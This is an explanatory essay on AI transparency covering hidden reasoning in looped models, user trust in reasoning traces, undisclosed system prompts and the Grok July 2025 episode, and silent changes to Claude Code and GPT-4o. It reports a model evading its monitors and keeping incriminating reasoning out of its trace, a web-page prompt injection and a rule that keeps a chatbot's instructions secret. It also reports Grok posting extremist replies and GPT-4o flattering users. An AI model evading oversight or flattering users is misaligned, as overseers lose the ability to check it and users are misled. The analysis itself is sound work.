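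In an ordinary model, the text passes once through a stack of layers, and the model then writes a token. With recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, some or all of the layers run several times first. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent …*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the reported design resembles one published by Geiping and colleagues in 2025. In that design, the early layers turn the text into a representation e, and a block of layers R updates a running state s:

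sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r.

The model outputs a token only after all r passes. The states between passes are lists of numbers that people can't read directly.

Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, gives the example of Nanbeige 4.2, which runs the same 22 layers twice. This gives it an effective depth of 44 layers without extra weights to store, but nearly doubles the computation. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched the performance of standard ones with 50% to 90% less computation. Those studies compare models of equal performance, whereas Raschka compares models with equal numbers of weights.

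In an ordinary transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token. In a model with L layers, a chain of reasoning that takes D layer-steps in sequence must therefore pass through text about D/L times. If the model runs its layers r times before writing each token, the number falls to about D/(L × r). For example, a chain of 440 steps needs about 20 written tokens in a 22-layer model, about 10 if the model runs its layers twice, and two if it runs them ten times. Looping therefore reduces how much reasoning the model has to write out, though it may still write more than the minimum.

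Raschka points out that a looped model can write out its reasoning like any other, although some of the coverage implied that looping removes the trace. Raschka adds that a larger ordinary model also needs fewer written steps. The LessWrong post similarly argues that a 32-layer model looped twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once.

The critics mostly worry about where the technique leads. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote in an X post quoted by Kahn that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, warned that the shift could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Tech Brew. Several experts told Kahn they were less concerned about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.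 The number of loops is easy to increase. For example, Geiping and colleagues trained their model with up to 32 loops and ran it with 64.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring traces, and OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique so that the reasoning stayed legible. Pachocki also said that Astra does not do substantially more hidden sequential computation than GPT-4, released in 2023. The LessWrong post infers from this that Astra probably uses three or four loops. Published research is also somewhat reassuring, since the largest looped model in the academic literature uses only two loops, and Nanbeige's developers found that further passes gained almost nothing.

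That reassurance depends on details OpenAI has not published. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, another LessWrong post, examines designs in which an early pass over a new token can use stored results from a late pass over previous tokens. In such a model, reasoning could continue from token to token without passing through the words, and the written trace could be filler. Limiting the loops per token would then not limit the total hidden reasoning. Nobody outside the company can say whether Astra works this way.

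OpenAI's own tests are better evidence than the argument over architecture. The system card reports that Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Davies and Bearman also quote the card's finding that the set of tasks Astra can do without a trace has "greatly expanded". In some tests, Astra evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. These were mostly artificial conditions, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary text. OpenAI also judges Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor.

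According to Mills, OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes an essay in which Pachocki acknowledges that the company's ability to rely on monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He expects the decline to continue for reasons unrelated to architecture. If he is right, a ban on looped models would slow but not stop the loss of readable reasoning. Published traces will become less useful to users as models get better at working without them.

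### What traces do to the people who read them

Length is the first obstacle to using a faithful trace. A trace of 20,000 tokens is about 15,000 words and takes about an hour to read, though the answer may fill only one paragraph. *ReTrace* (2025) started from the premise that raw text presents reasoning poorly, and compared two interactive diagrams with the raw trace on comprehension, workload, task time and trust. Most companies instead shorten the trace to a summary, which saves readers time but may omit steps they need to see.

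A reader can also feel informed without being able to judge the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) randomly assigned people to five groups, each shown a different kind of explanation, such as the full trace or a summary of it. Participants saw eight problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics, rated their trust in the system, and said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. That last question measures whether people felt they understood. Someone could sincerely say yes and be wrong if the trace left out a hint that decided the answer.

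*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses more demanding measures: whether readers can tell what each step contributes, whether they can find the step where an error began, and whether their trust matches the evidence they see. A display could help readers understand what each step contributes and still leave them trusting the output more or less than the evidence warrants.

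*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) provides the clearest evidence of over-reliance. Participants read chains of reasoning, some with errors the researchers had inserted, and reported whether they agreed with the model and trusted it. The more they agreed and trusted, the fewer errors they caught. Trust seemed to depend mainly on whether they accepted the model's conclusion, rather than on the quality of its reasoning.

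These are correlations, and the causation could run in either direction. Trust may make people read less carefully, but someone who has missed an error also has no reason to lose trust. Either way, being shown the reasoning did not reliably protect people from relying on a flawed answer.

Participants had particular difficulty noticing that a step was missing. The researchers suggest that people may fill the gap themselves, as they do in everyday arguments that leave a premise unstated. A trace that omits a decisive hint is also incomplete, so people reading it will probably have trouble noticing that it is unfaithful. The comparison isn't exact, since the study removed steps from an argument and a hint is an outside influence. But a missing hint should be even harder to notice, because the argument can look complete without it.

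### A full trace that still misleads

Suppose the woman with the blood pressure tablets uses a chatbot that shows its whole trace, and says in her question that she assumes ibuprofen is fine because the shop sells it without a prescription. The trace includes the points that ibuprofen is a common painkiller, that many people take it for short periods, and that a low dose carries less risk than a high one. It ends with the conclusion that a few days' use should be all right, and the answer repeats this.

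She reads every line and finds nothing false. But suppose that without her remark, the model would usually have told her to check with a pharmacist first, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some of these tablets work less well. Then her remark changed the advice, and the trace does not mention it. The company has withheld nothing, but she is still wrong about why she got this answer. The example is invented, but it follows the pattern of Young's sycophancy hints. When those hints changed the answer, the traces failed to acknowledge them in almost half of the cases.

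She could discover the influence by running a small version of the hint experiment. She would ask the question in new chats, several times with the remark and several times without it, since one pair of answers might differ by chance. If the model approved the ibuprofen nine times out of ten with the remark and twice out of ten without it, the remark would be the likely cause. She needs only the answers for this test, but she would have to suspect the remark first, and the trace gives her no reason to.

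A raw trace would still show her which steps the model wrote down, including whether it mentioned her tablets, misread the name of the drug, or made an arithmetic mistake in the dose. A summary is less reliable for checking these things, because the model that wrote it may have left out the relevant line.

Identifying what caused an answer requires knowing what the model would have done if something had been different. The trace records only one run, so it can suggest a cause but cannot confirm it. Confirming it takes repeated runs with one thing changed, or direct study of the network's internal activity. A user can change her own wording and try again, but she can't change the instructions that the company placed above her question.

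## Undisclosed system prompts

With most chatbots, the woman asking about ibuprofen can't read those instructions either. If they include a rule to keep warnings short, she gets a shorter warning and no sign that there was more to say. A company could easily address this complaint by publishing the instructions, since it already has the text. Publishing them would explain the model's behavior only to the extent that the text is complete and the model follows it.

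### What the instructions cover

A model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one run of text, with markers showing who wrote each part, and developers train it to give some parts priority. *Who Controls the Conversation?*, by Anna Neumann, Yulu Pi and Jatinder Singh, reproduces an example from Wallace and colleagues (2024). A user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won last night, and one of the web pages the model finds contains an instruction to email the conversation to an attacker. The system prompt has the highest priority, followed by the user's message, the model's own output and then web results, so the model ignores the instruction and reports the score.

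Under the same ranking, the system prompt takes priority over a user's conflicting request. If the prompt forbids copyrighted material, a model asked for a picture of Mario and Luigi should refuse. There may also be several layers of instructions. A pharmacy chain that builds a chatbot on another company's model can write its own prompt, subject to the rules of the model's maker, and any preferences the customer saves rank below both. But models learn this ranking through training, which is imperfect. The study cites research in which models failed to follow their system prompts, particularly in long conversations or when the instructions were complex.

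The researchers collected 1,309 system prompts to find out what people put in them. They coded 41 by hand, used a language model to extract recurring ideas from the whole collection, and sorted the resulting 240 concepts into seven topics.

| Topic | What the instructions cover | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| AI role and identity | Who the chatbot is supposed to be | Act as a financial guide for US citizens abroad |
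| Capabilities and domain specifics | What it can do and knows about | Offer a web search when the question is time-sensitive |
| Communication style and structure | Tone, layout and fit to the user | Adapt to the user's knowledge and interests |
| Compliance, safety and security | Harm, law and confidentiality | Avoid medical, financial or legal advice |
| Deployment and operation | Tools and technical setting | The chat box is on the left and the editor on the right |
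| Intrinsic values and principles | Objectivity, privacy and similar principles | Never invent details of the user's history |
| Response quality | Accuracy, relevance and sources | Skip personal blogs and forums unless they are relevant |

Several of these could change the ibuprofen answer, most obviously the rule against medical advice. The researchers chose examples to represent each of the seven topics, and the examples for four topics include orders to keep the instructions secret.

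Most of the prompts in the collection are for single-purpose bots. One online repository of customised versions of ChatGPT supplied 1,107 prompts, and only 32 came from official channels. The seven topics are therefore a good guide to what people write in system prompts, but a weaker guide to the prompts behind the largest chatbots, many of which the researchers could obtain only as leaked copies.

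### A survey that explained system prompts first

The researchers then surveyed 109 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 89% wanted transparency about system prompts, at least in some situations. Some mentioned legal, medical or financial guidance, and one became curious about the prompt when a chatbot ignored or rejected an innocent request.

Of the 97 people who answered the question about timing, 60% wanted to see information about the prompt at first use, 55% when the company updated the system, and 55% in the settings. They could choose several moments, and for each one they also chose a format. The whole prompt received 27% of these 333 format choices and a summary 23%. These figures don't show how many people wanted to read a whole prompt, although the paper's table of key findings presents them as shares of participants. Preferences varied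 with the moment. In the settings, 47% of choices were for the whole prompt and 15% for a summary, while at the start of a new chat 18% were for the whole prompt and 39% for a summary.

Participants saw risks in disclosure. Most (73%) agreed that attackers could exploit the wording of a published prompt, 57% that it could help people misuse the system, and 40% that critics could use it to accuse a company of political bias. At least 67 of the 109 participants must have both wanted some transparency and agreed that there was a security risk. Most (79%) also wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it without restriction.

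The respondents were unusually well informed. Two-thirds had a university degree, 44% used AI at least daily, and more than half lived in the UK or the US. When asked whether they had been aware that system prompts exist, 43% said they had known, 45% said they had suspected it, and only 12% said they had been unaware. The first two figures may be too high, because the survey explained what a system prompt is before asking the question, and people can easily feel they had suspected something once they have been told about it.

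The explanation probably affected the 89% too. Before the questions on transparency, participants divided 100 points among ten possible risks, one of which was that prompts might put company goals above their own. They also read real excerpts from the prompts of Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. One excerpt told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, which gave participants a reason to want to see the rest.

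Without an explanation, though, many people could not have answered. The 89% is best read as how many people want the system prompt once they know what it is, not how many users currently miss it. Few of Smith and colleagues' respondents chose the system prompt when they could pick only three features.

### Grok in July 2025

The excerpt about politically incorrect claims was in Grok's public prompt only briefly. xAI had started publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, after two unauthorised changes to them, according to *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (Future of Life Institute, 2025). *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the company added the instruction to the public prompt over the July 4 weekend. By the morning of July 8, users were accusing Grok of a rightward tilt. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*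 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) links the accusations to another new instruction, which told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.

That day Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and deleted the line about politically incorrect claims on July 9. Outsiders reasonably suspected the lines they could see. On July 10, Willison guessed that the instructions about media bias and political incorrectness had caused the problem.

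xAI's explanation was different. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's statement that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to other code accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Through a series of tests, including ones that removed parts of the instructions, xAI identified three lines as the cause. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. By xAI's account, these lines made Grok go along with extremist posts when it should have refused.

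Willison found on July 12 that the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in its public repository. People who read the published prompt therefore saw accurate text but probably blamed the wrong lines. The evidence doesn't support more certainty, because xAI ran the tests itself and had reason to prefer an accidental cause to a deliberate edit. *Who Controls the Conversation?* attributes the July episode to "unauthorized changes", but xAI blamed outdated code in the statement that Engadget quotes.

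A few lines in a prompt can have this effect only on a model that is susceptible to it. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a small prompt change would not push other companies' models into racism, so the episode also pointed to weaker safety training at xAI.

The repository was more useful for following the repairs. *Who Controls the Conversation?* shows that xAI added a milder permission to be politically incorrect on July 12 and removed a line that allowed vulgarity on July 15. xAI also added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. That instruction addressed a separate fault in the newly released Grok 4, which sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering a controversial question. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* points out that the system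 prompt had not told it to do so. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked for the company's. The published prompt therefore could not have revealed the cause of the searches.

Willison suggested that xAI make the repository update automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. This would have closed the gap only if the system also recorded instructions that other code added by accident.

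### What companies publish

Anthropic has published system prompts for its chat apps since August 2024. Willison (2024) welcomed the first three that month in *Anthropic Release Notes*. The company keeps earlier versions online, so readers can compare them. But Anthropic's *System prompts* states that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Other chats, including all chats with web search on, use unpublished versions.

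xAI's practice is less clear. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed prompts that xAI had published for Grok on its website and on X, along with text that xAI inserts before the instructions of businesses using its API. But Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major lab that published the prompts for its chat products. Either xAI had stopped maintaining its prompt repository or Willison did not count it. In July 2026, xAI released the code of its programming tool Grok Build, including the main system prompt, after users discovered that the tool could upload whole folders of their files to the company.

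| Company | Prompts published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One core version for the Claude apps | Versions with web search; tool and feature instructions; Claude Code and Cowork |
| xAI | Several Grok products (as of November 2025); Grok Build | The old instructions blamed for July 2025, until xAI quoted lines from them |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | None for their main chatbots (as of November 2025) | The prompts of those chatbots |

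DeepSeek and Meta had released the weights of their leading models, but in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that neither disclosed the system prompt it used in its own service.

The omissions can matter to users. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) noticed that the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned the tool that lets Claude end a conversation. When asked, Claude still described rules for using it, and explained that the core prompt is followed by instructions for whichever features are switched on, such as memory, web search, citations and files. For the woman asking about ibuprofen, the rules on searching and citing sources may matter more than anything in the core prompt.

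Claude's account fits Anthropic's admission that it uses unpublished versions of its system prompts, but a model's description of its own prompt is weak evidence. In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version of Grok, had refused to reveal its prompt. Willison later added that the refusal might have been a display fault. In another exchange, the model produced a prompt, but Willison could not rule out that it was the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a web search.

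These publications also don't cover prompts that other businesses write. Anthropic's pages don't apply to its API, so a customer of the pharmacy chain's chatbot would have to rely on the pharmacy to disclose its prompt. She may get little help, since *Who Controls the Conversation?* quotes guidance from a Microsoft workshop that recommends telling a chatbot to decline requests for its instructions because they are "confidential and permanent".

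### What governments ask for

*Who Controls the Conversation?* refers to government mandates that AI vendors disclose system prompts. The US purchasing rule is weaker. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, tells federal agencies to request four things from anyone selling them a language model: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. System prompts are on a separate list of information that an agency may request if it decides it needs more. That list also includes prompts and filters added by a vendor that did not develop the model.

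The memorandum does not require agencies to publish what they obtain. National security systems are exempt, and the rule expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

One clause gives companies an incentive to be open with users as well. It bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A company might argue that publishing a slanted instruction makes it acceptable, though Vought does not say whether a page of documentation would count as readily accessible.

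Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI agree to write a report on each model that includes its system prompt and a specification of how the model should behave. The report is for the EU's AI Office, so users may still not learn what is in it.

A regulator who obtains a prompt still has to find out whether the model obeys it. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, warn that officials could end up certifying what a company intended rather than how its model behaves. A vendor could instruct a model to be neutral but train it to lean one way. Even an honest vendor would have to decide what neutrality requires, such as whether to present contested evidence or refuse a false premise. Neumann and colleagues propose that companies supply test results with each version of the prompt and repeat the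 tests after every change.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have a security reason to keep prompts private, because someone who knows the wording of a safety instruction can look for gaps in it. Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt helped Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than the same model did through the API without a system prompt.

However, many prompts leak. By July 2025, the most popular collection of them on GitHub had 65,900 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks. An attacker will look there, but a person asking about tablets will not, so secrecy mostly keeps prompts from people who pose no threat. Still, leaked copies can be incomplete or out of date, and secrecy requires some extra effort from attackers.

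Anthropic's own practice better answers the objection that publishing a system prompt helps attackers. Its prompt for Fable 5.1 describes tricks it expects people to use to get song lyrics, such as pasting in a song line by line and claiming to have written it. Anthropic evidently considers that risk acceptable, though its choice doesn't show how much easier publication makes an attack. Leaking lyrics is also less harmful than helping someone build a weapon. If a prompt includes instructions about weapons, a company could withhold the sensitive lines and mark where it cut them.

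The trade-secret argument is weak for the largest companies, whose models are much harder to copy than their prompts. xAI published Grok's prompts under a licence that lets others reuse them. The argument is stronger for a small business whose whole product is a prompt on top of someone else's model. The 1,107 prompts for customised versions of ChatGPT averaged 2,841 characters, about a page of text. A rival who copies that page has most of the product. Such a business could still tell users which topics and sources it has ruled out without revealing the rest of the prompt.

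The case for publication is also strongest for those exclusions. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* describes criticism of an instruction for Grok 3 to avoid sources unflattering to Musk and Donald Trump. A user who asked who spreads misinformation would have received a normal-looking answer, with no sign that the company had removed some of the evidence. Publishing such an instruction does expose a company to accusations of bias, which 40% of the survey's participants accepted as a valid worry, but in this case the accusation would have been fair.

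### What a summary must keep

The nine Anthropic prompts in the study averaged 11,714 characters, or about 2,000 words. Reading one would take about eight minutes, and few people will do that before asking a chatbot a question. *Who Controls the Conversation?* proposes a short "Prompt Quick Guide", with the full text in the settings. Its sample guide describes the prompt as prioritising safety, for example by flagging harmful content, and accuracy, by citing recent, verified sources. Almost any company could say the same of its chatbot, so users would learn nothing about this one from the guide.

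A more useful test is whether knowing about a line would change how someone reads an answer. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) begins with product information, such as the fact that voice mode works in cars, which a summary can leave out. The summary should keep passages like the one Willison quoted in August 2026, in which Anthropic told Claude how to discuss the US export controls that had made the company suspend two of its models in June. The instruction to give a fair and accurate account is harmless, but a user who asks Claude about a dispute between Anthropic and the government should know that Anthropic wrote Claude's instructions on the subject.

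By this test, a summary should also include subjects the chatbot must refuse, sources it must avoid, and any rule that shortens advice or warnings. Summaries can easily omit rules of the last kind. Willison uses an OpenAI model to summarise each change to Claude's prompts, because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own. For Fable 5.1, the OpenAI model listed five points, on copyrighted images, lyrics, illegal drugs, emotional dependence and rude users. It left out a new instruction to keep answers concise and "disclaimers and caveats" brief. The omission is understandable, because Willison had asked only for the most interesting changes, but that instruction was the most important one for a woman with blood pressure tablets.

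Even a careful editor summarizing a system prompt would miss some important lines, because an instruction's effect depends on the model and the other instructions around it. xAI named "Keep it engaging" as part of what went wrong with Grok, though the line would look like padding in any prompt. Every summary should therefore link to the full text. It should also state which instructions the company has not published, and carry a date, because a prompt can change while the model's name stays the same, as happened when Anthropic changed the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 in January 2026, three months after the prompt's first version.

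## Silent changes and changelogs

When users say that a company changed the model, the company may have put new weights under the old name, altered the product layer, or served the request with a different model or a compressed copy. It may also have changed nothing, and the users had a run of bad answers. Users can rarely tell which of these happened, so they depend on the company to record its changes and tell them.

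### How each one happens

Companies often keep training a model after releasing it. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, people using ChatGPT got new weights under the same name. Programmers can usually avoid such a switch by asking for a pinned version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of plain gpt-4o.

An engineer can change the product layer without training the model. They can edit a system prompt in minutes, as xAI did with Grok's, or change how long the model reasons by default and how much of the earlier conversation it receives.

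A request may also go to a different model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports complaints on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, passes work to the smaller Haiku model more often than users expect, and that only detailed logs show it. Quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, is even harder to detect. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller version needs fewer chips, but rounding the weights slightly changes the probability of each next token. Users often suspect companies of doing this when demand is high. Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models, and its customers cannot inspect the copy that served them.

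Users can also mistake chance for a change in the model. Suppose a chatbot succeeds at 80% of tasks, and 100,000 people each give it ten. About 3,300 of them will see it fail at least half the time, and some will probably ask online what happened to it. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in the second half of 2023, and that the company denied making significant changes to its models after release. The article adds that such complaints often turn out to be caused by the tools or servers around the model, so users could be right that the service got worse even if the model itself had not changed.

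### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In the spring of 2026, many users reported that it had become careless and forgetful. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, Anthropic traced the reports to three changes in the product layer and said that the API was unaffected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought so long that the tool seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic later called the change the wrong trade-off.

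The March 26 change was meant to save time and money. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new message. Anthropic's servers cache recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper, but discard it after a period of inactivity. Anthropic therefore decided to drop the old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program instead dropped it at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The requests also kept missing the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

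Long-idle sessions, which Anthropic described as a corner case, are ordinary for some users. Willison (2026) had 11 open when the postmortem appeared, and estimated spending more time in such sessions than in recently started ones.

On April 16, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and no more than 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. The instruction was meant to make the new Opus 4.7 less wordy, but it also applied to older models. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the instruction on April 20.

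Each change affected different people at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. Some staff were using builds of the program that differed from the public one.

### The analysis of the session files

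*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) is a complaint that includes Claude's analysis of the user's logs, covering 6,852 session files from four programming projects. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) says the analysis was apparently the work of Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD.

Claude read 6.6 files for every edit it made from January 30 to February 12, and 2.0 from March 8 to March 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The user interrupted it 0.9 times per thousand actions in the early period and 5.9 times in March.

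A change to the display made these figures harder to interpret. The logs contained readable reasoning until March 4. Anthropic then began hiding it, from 1.5% of reasoning blocks on March 5 to all of them by March 12. The user had reported the decline in quality on March 8, when the hidden share passed half, and the analysis linked the decline to the hiding. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that the company had changed only what users saw and had not reduced the thinking. He added that when Claude analysed logs without the reasoning, it might have assumed that none had taken place.

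The analysis contains evidence for Cherny's view. Each block carries an encrypted signature whose length correlated closely with that of the visible reasoning (r = 0.971), so benvanik could estimate how much the model was thinking even after the text disappeared. The estimated median was about 2,200 characters in early February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March, and 600 once all the reasoning was hidden. If the estimates are right, the thinking had shrunk before Anthropic hid it and did not shrink further afterwards. But hiding it removed users' most direct way to check how much the model was thinking.

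The timing also doesn't fit Anthropic's postmortem. Most of the fall in reading came before March 4, when none of the three changes in the postmortem had happened yet. Reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16. A more likely cause is adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason. Cherny said this became the default on February 9, with the launch of Opus 4.6. In another reply, he told a user whose sessions were already at high effort that adaptive thinking seemed to have given too little reasoning to some turns. The turns in which Claude had invented facts contained no reasoning. Cherny suggested switching the feature off, but one user who did so still got poor results. The postmortem does not list adaptive thinking among the causes.

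The user's work had also changed, which weakens the comparison. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more, across ten projects, by early March. The percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the early period and nearly 15,000 in the later one, so the baseline rests on much less work. In response to the problem, the user wrote a program that detected Claude giving up early. It recorded 173 cases after March 8 and none before, probably because it had not been running before then. The analysis shows that this user's sessions got worse, but not how much of the decline was due to adaptive thinking, the default effort or the heavier workload.

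It found that after March 8, the estimated thinking was lower outside American working hours (485 characters) than during them (589), which counts against the popular theory that the service was worst when American offices were busy.

### What users were told

Anthropic argues that it announced the change to the default effort level. Its *Changelog* (2026) has an entry for the change on March 4, and Cherny said that a pop-up in Claude Code explained the new default and let people opt out. Claude Code also displayed the effort level the first few times people opened it.

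Many users gave a different account. Nolan reports complaints that the company had not highlighted the change. A person replying to Cherny on the forum Hacker News had not known about it "until the quality of output nosedived", and lost perhaps a day's work. Chaban (2026), in *Claude Code Defaults to Medium Effort Now. Here's How to Fix It*, noticed shallower plans before learning of the change. On March 12, the changelog entry helped him trace them to the version released on March 4.

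The two accounts are compatible, because people dismiss pop-ups and few read release notes. The wording probably mattered too. In its entry, Anthropic described medium effort as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and did not mention the slightly worse results in its own tests, so even a careful reader would have had little reason to switch back. The company later added startup notices and an effort selector, but most users stayed on medium, which some may have preferred. According to Nolan, Pro subscribers using Claude's desktop app or Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work, could not change the default.

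The company's defence also covers only one of the three changes in the postmortem. The table compares all three, along with the hidden reasoning, against the changelog.

| Change | When it applied | What the changelog recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort by default | March 4 to April 7 for some customers, April 22 for others | The change and both reversals |
| Old reasoning dropped at every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Neither the change nor the fix |
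| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Neither the change nor its removal |
| Reasoning hidden from view | In stages from March 5 | An entry on April 1 |

The April 10 entry has more than 40 items, but not the bug fix that mattered most to people with idle sessions. Anthropic's notes for April 20 include the alignment of Devanagari script in the terminal, but not the removal of the word limits. Anthropic could not have listed the bug before it knew about it, but it could have said on March 26 that it would clear old reasoning after an hour of inactivity. Users who found the model forgetful after a break could then have suspected that change.

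The dates in the postmortem need correcting too. Anthropic wrote that it reversed the effort change on April 7. According to the changelog, the reversal that day covered Team and Enterprise customers and people paying through the API or a cloud provider. Anthropic announced the return to high effort for Pro and Max subscribers in release notes on April 22, two days after the date it gave for resolving all three problems. A Max subscriber who read the postmortem and remembered bad results from mid-April might have blamed chance, although the lower setting still applied then.

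Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's prompt more widely, introduce risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the public build. It also opened an account on X to explain its decisions. It did not promise to list prompt changes in the changelog, which one Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ had requested. An outside site, Tech Dev Notes, lists some of them. Its *Claude Code 2.1.190* (2026) lists reworded prompts in a June release, including the instructions for planning and managing context.

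### Why one user cannot settle it

A 3% drop is too small for one person to detect. Suppose the old version succeeds at 80% of tasks and the new one at 77%. A fair test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and should catch a real fall of this size 80% of the time. The number of trials needed for each version is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

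Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The values z₁ = 1.960 and z₂ = 0.8416 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. This gives

n = 2.8016² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.03²
= 7.849 × 0.3371 ÷ 0.0009
≈ 2,940

The test therefore takes about 5,880 trials. A programmer who gives Claude Code 20 tasks a day would need 147 days with each version, but the word limits lasted four days.

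Larger falls are much easier to detect because the difference between the rates is squared. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 291 trials per version, but a fall from 80% to 60% takes only about 79. A heavy user may well be right that the tool has become much worse, but is mostly guessing if they say it is slightly worse.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are equally hard before and after the change, which wasn't true for the user with the session files. Running the same tasks on both versions would fix this and usually require fewer trials, but chatbot users normally can't run the old version. Pooling users' reports doesn't solve the problem either, because people with bad results are more likely to post. The company can best run the test because it has the logs and the old version, though even Anthropic needed weeks to find the causes.

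### GPT-4o: an update and a removal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update on April 25, 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, according to a company account quoted in Willison (2025). Over those few days, a person asking the same question could have received answers from the new weights with the old prompt, the new weights with the edited prompt, or the old weights, all under the name GPT-4o.

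Users could recognise this change far more easily than the ones in Claude Code, because they could notice it from a single absurdly flattering reply rather than thousands of trials. OpenAI had some warning, since a few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy and, as The Decoder reports, relied on other, positive results.

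OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. It admitted that its release notes had included too little information and promised to announce future updates. A company's guess about what users will notice is a poor basis for deciding what to tell them, especially when, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, one default personality serves 500 million people a week. In the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user asked when people would get an account of the model's day-to-day differences and complained that a Twitter post was not enough.

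The removal of GPT-4o raised a different complaint. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it took GPT-4o and several other models out of ChatGPT's menu. Users could see what had changed. People objected because they preferred GPT-4o, had built habits around it, or had become attached to it, and they had no time to prepare. OpenAI restored it for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT again in February 2026 after about two weeks' notice.

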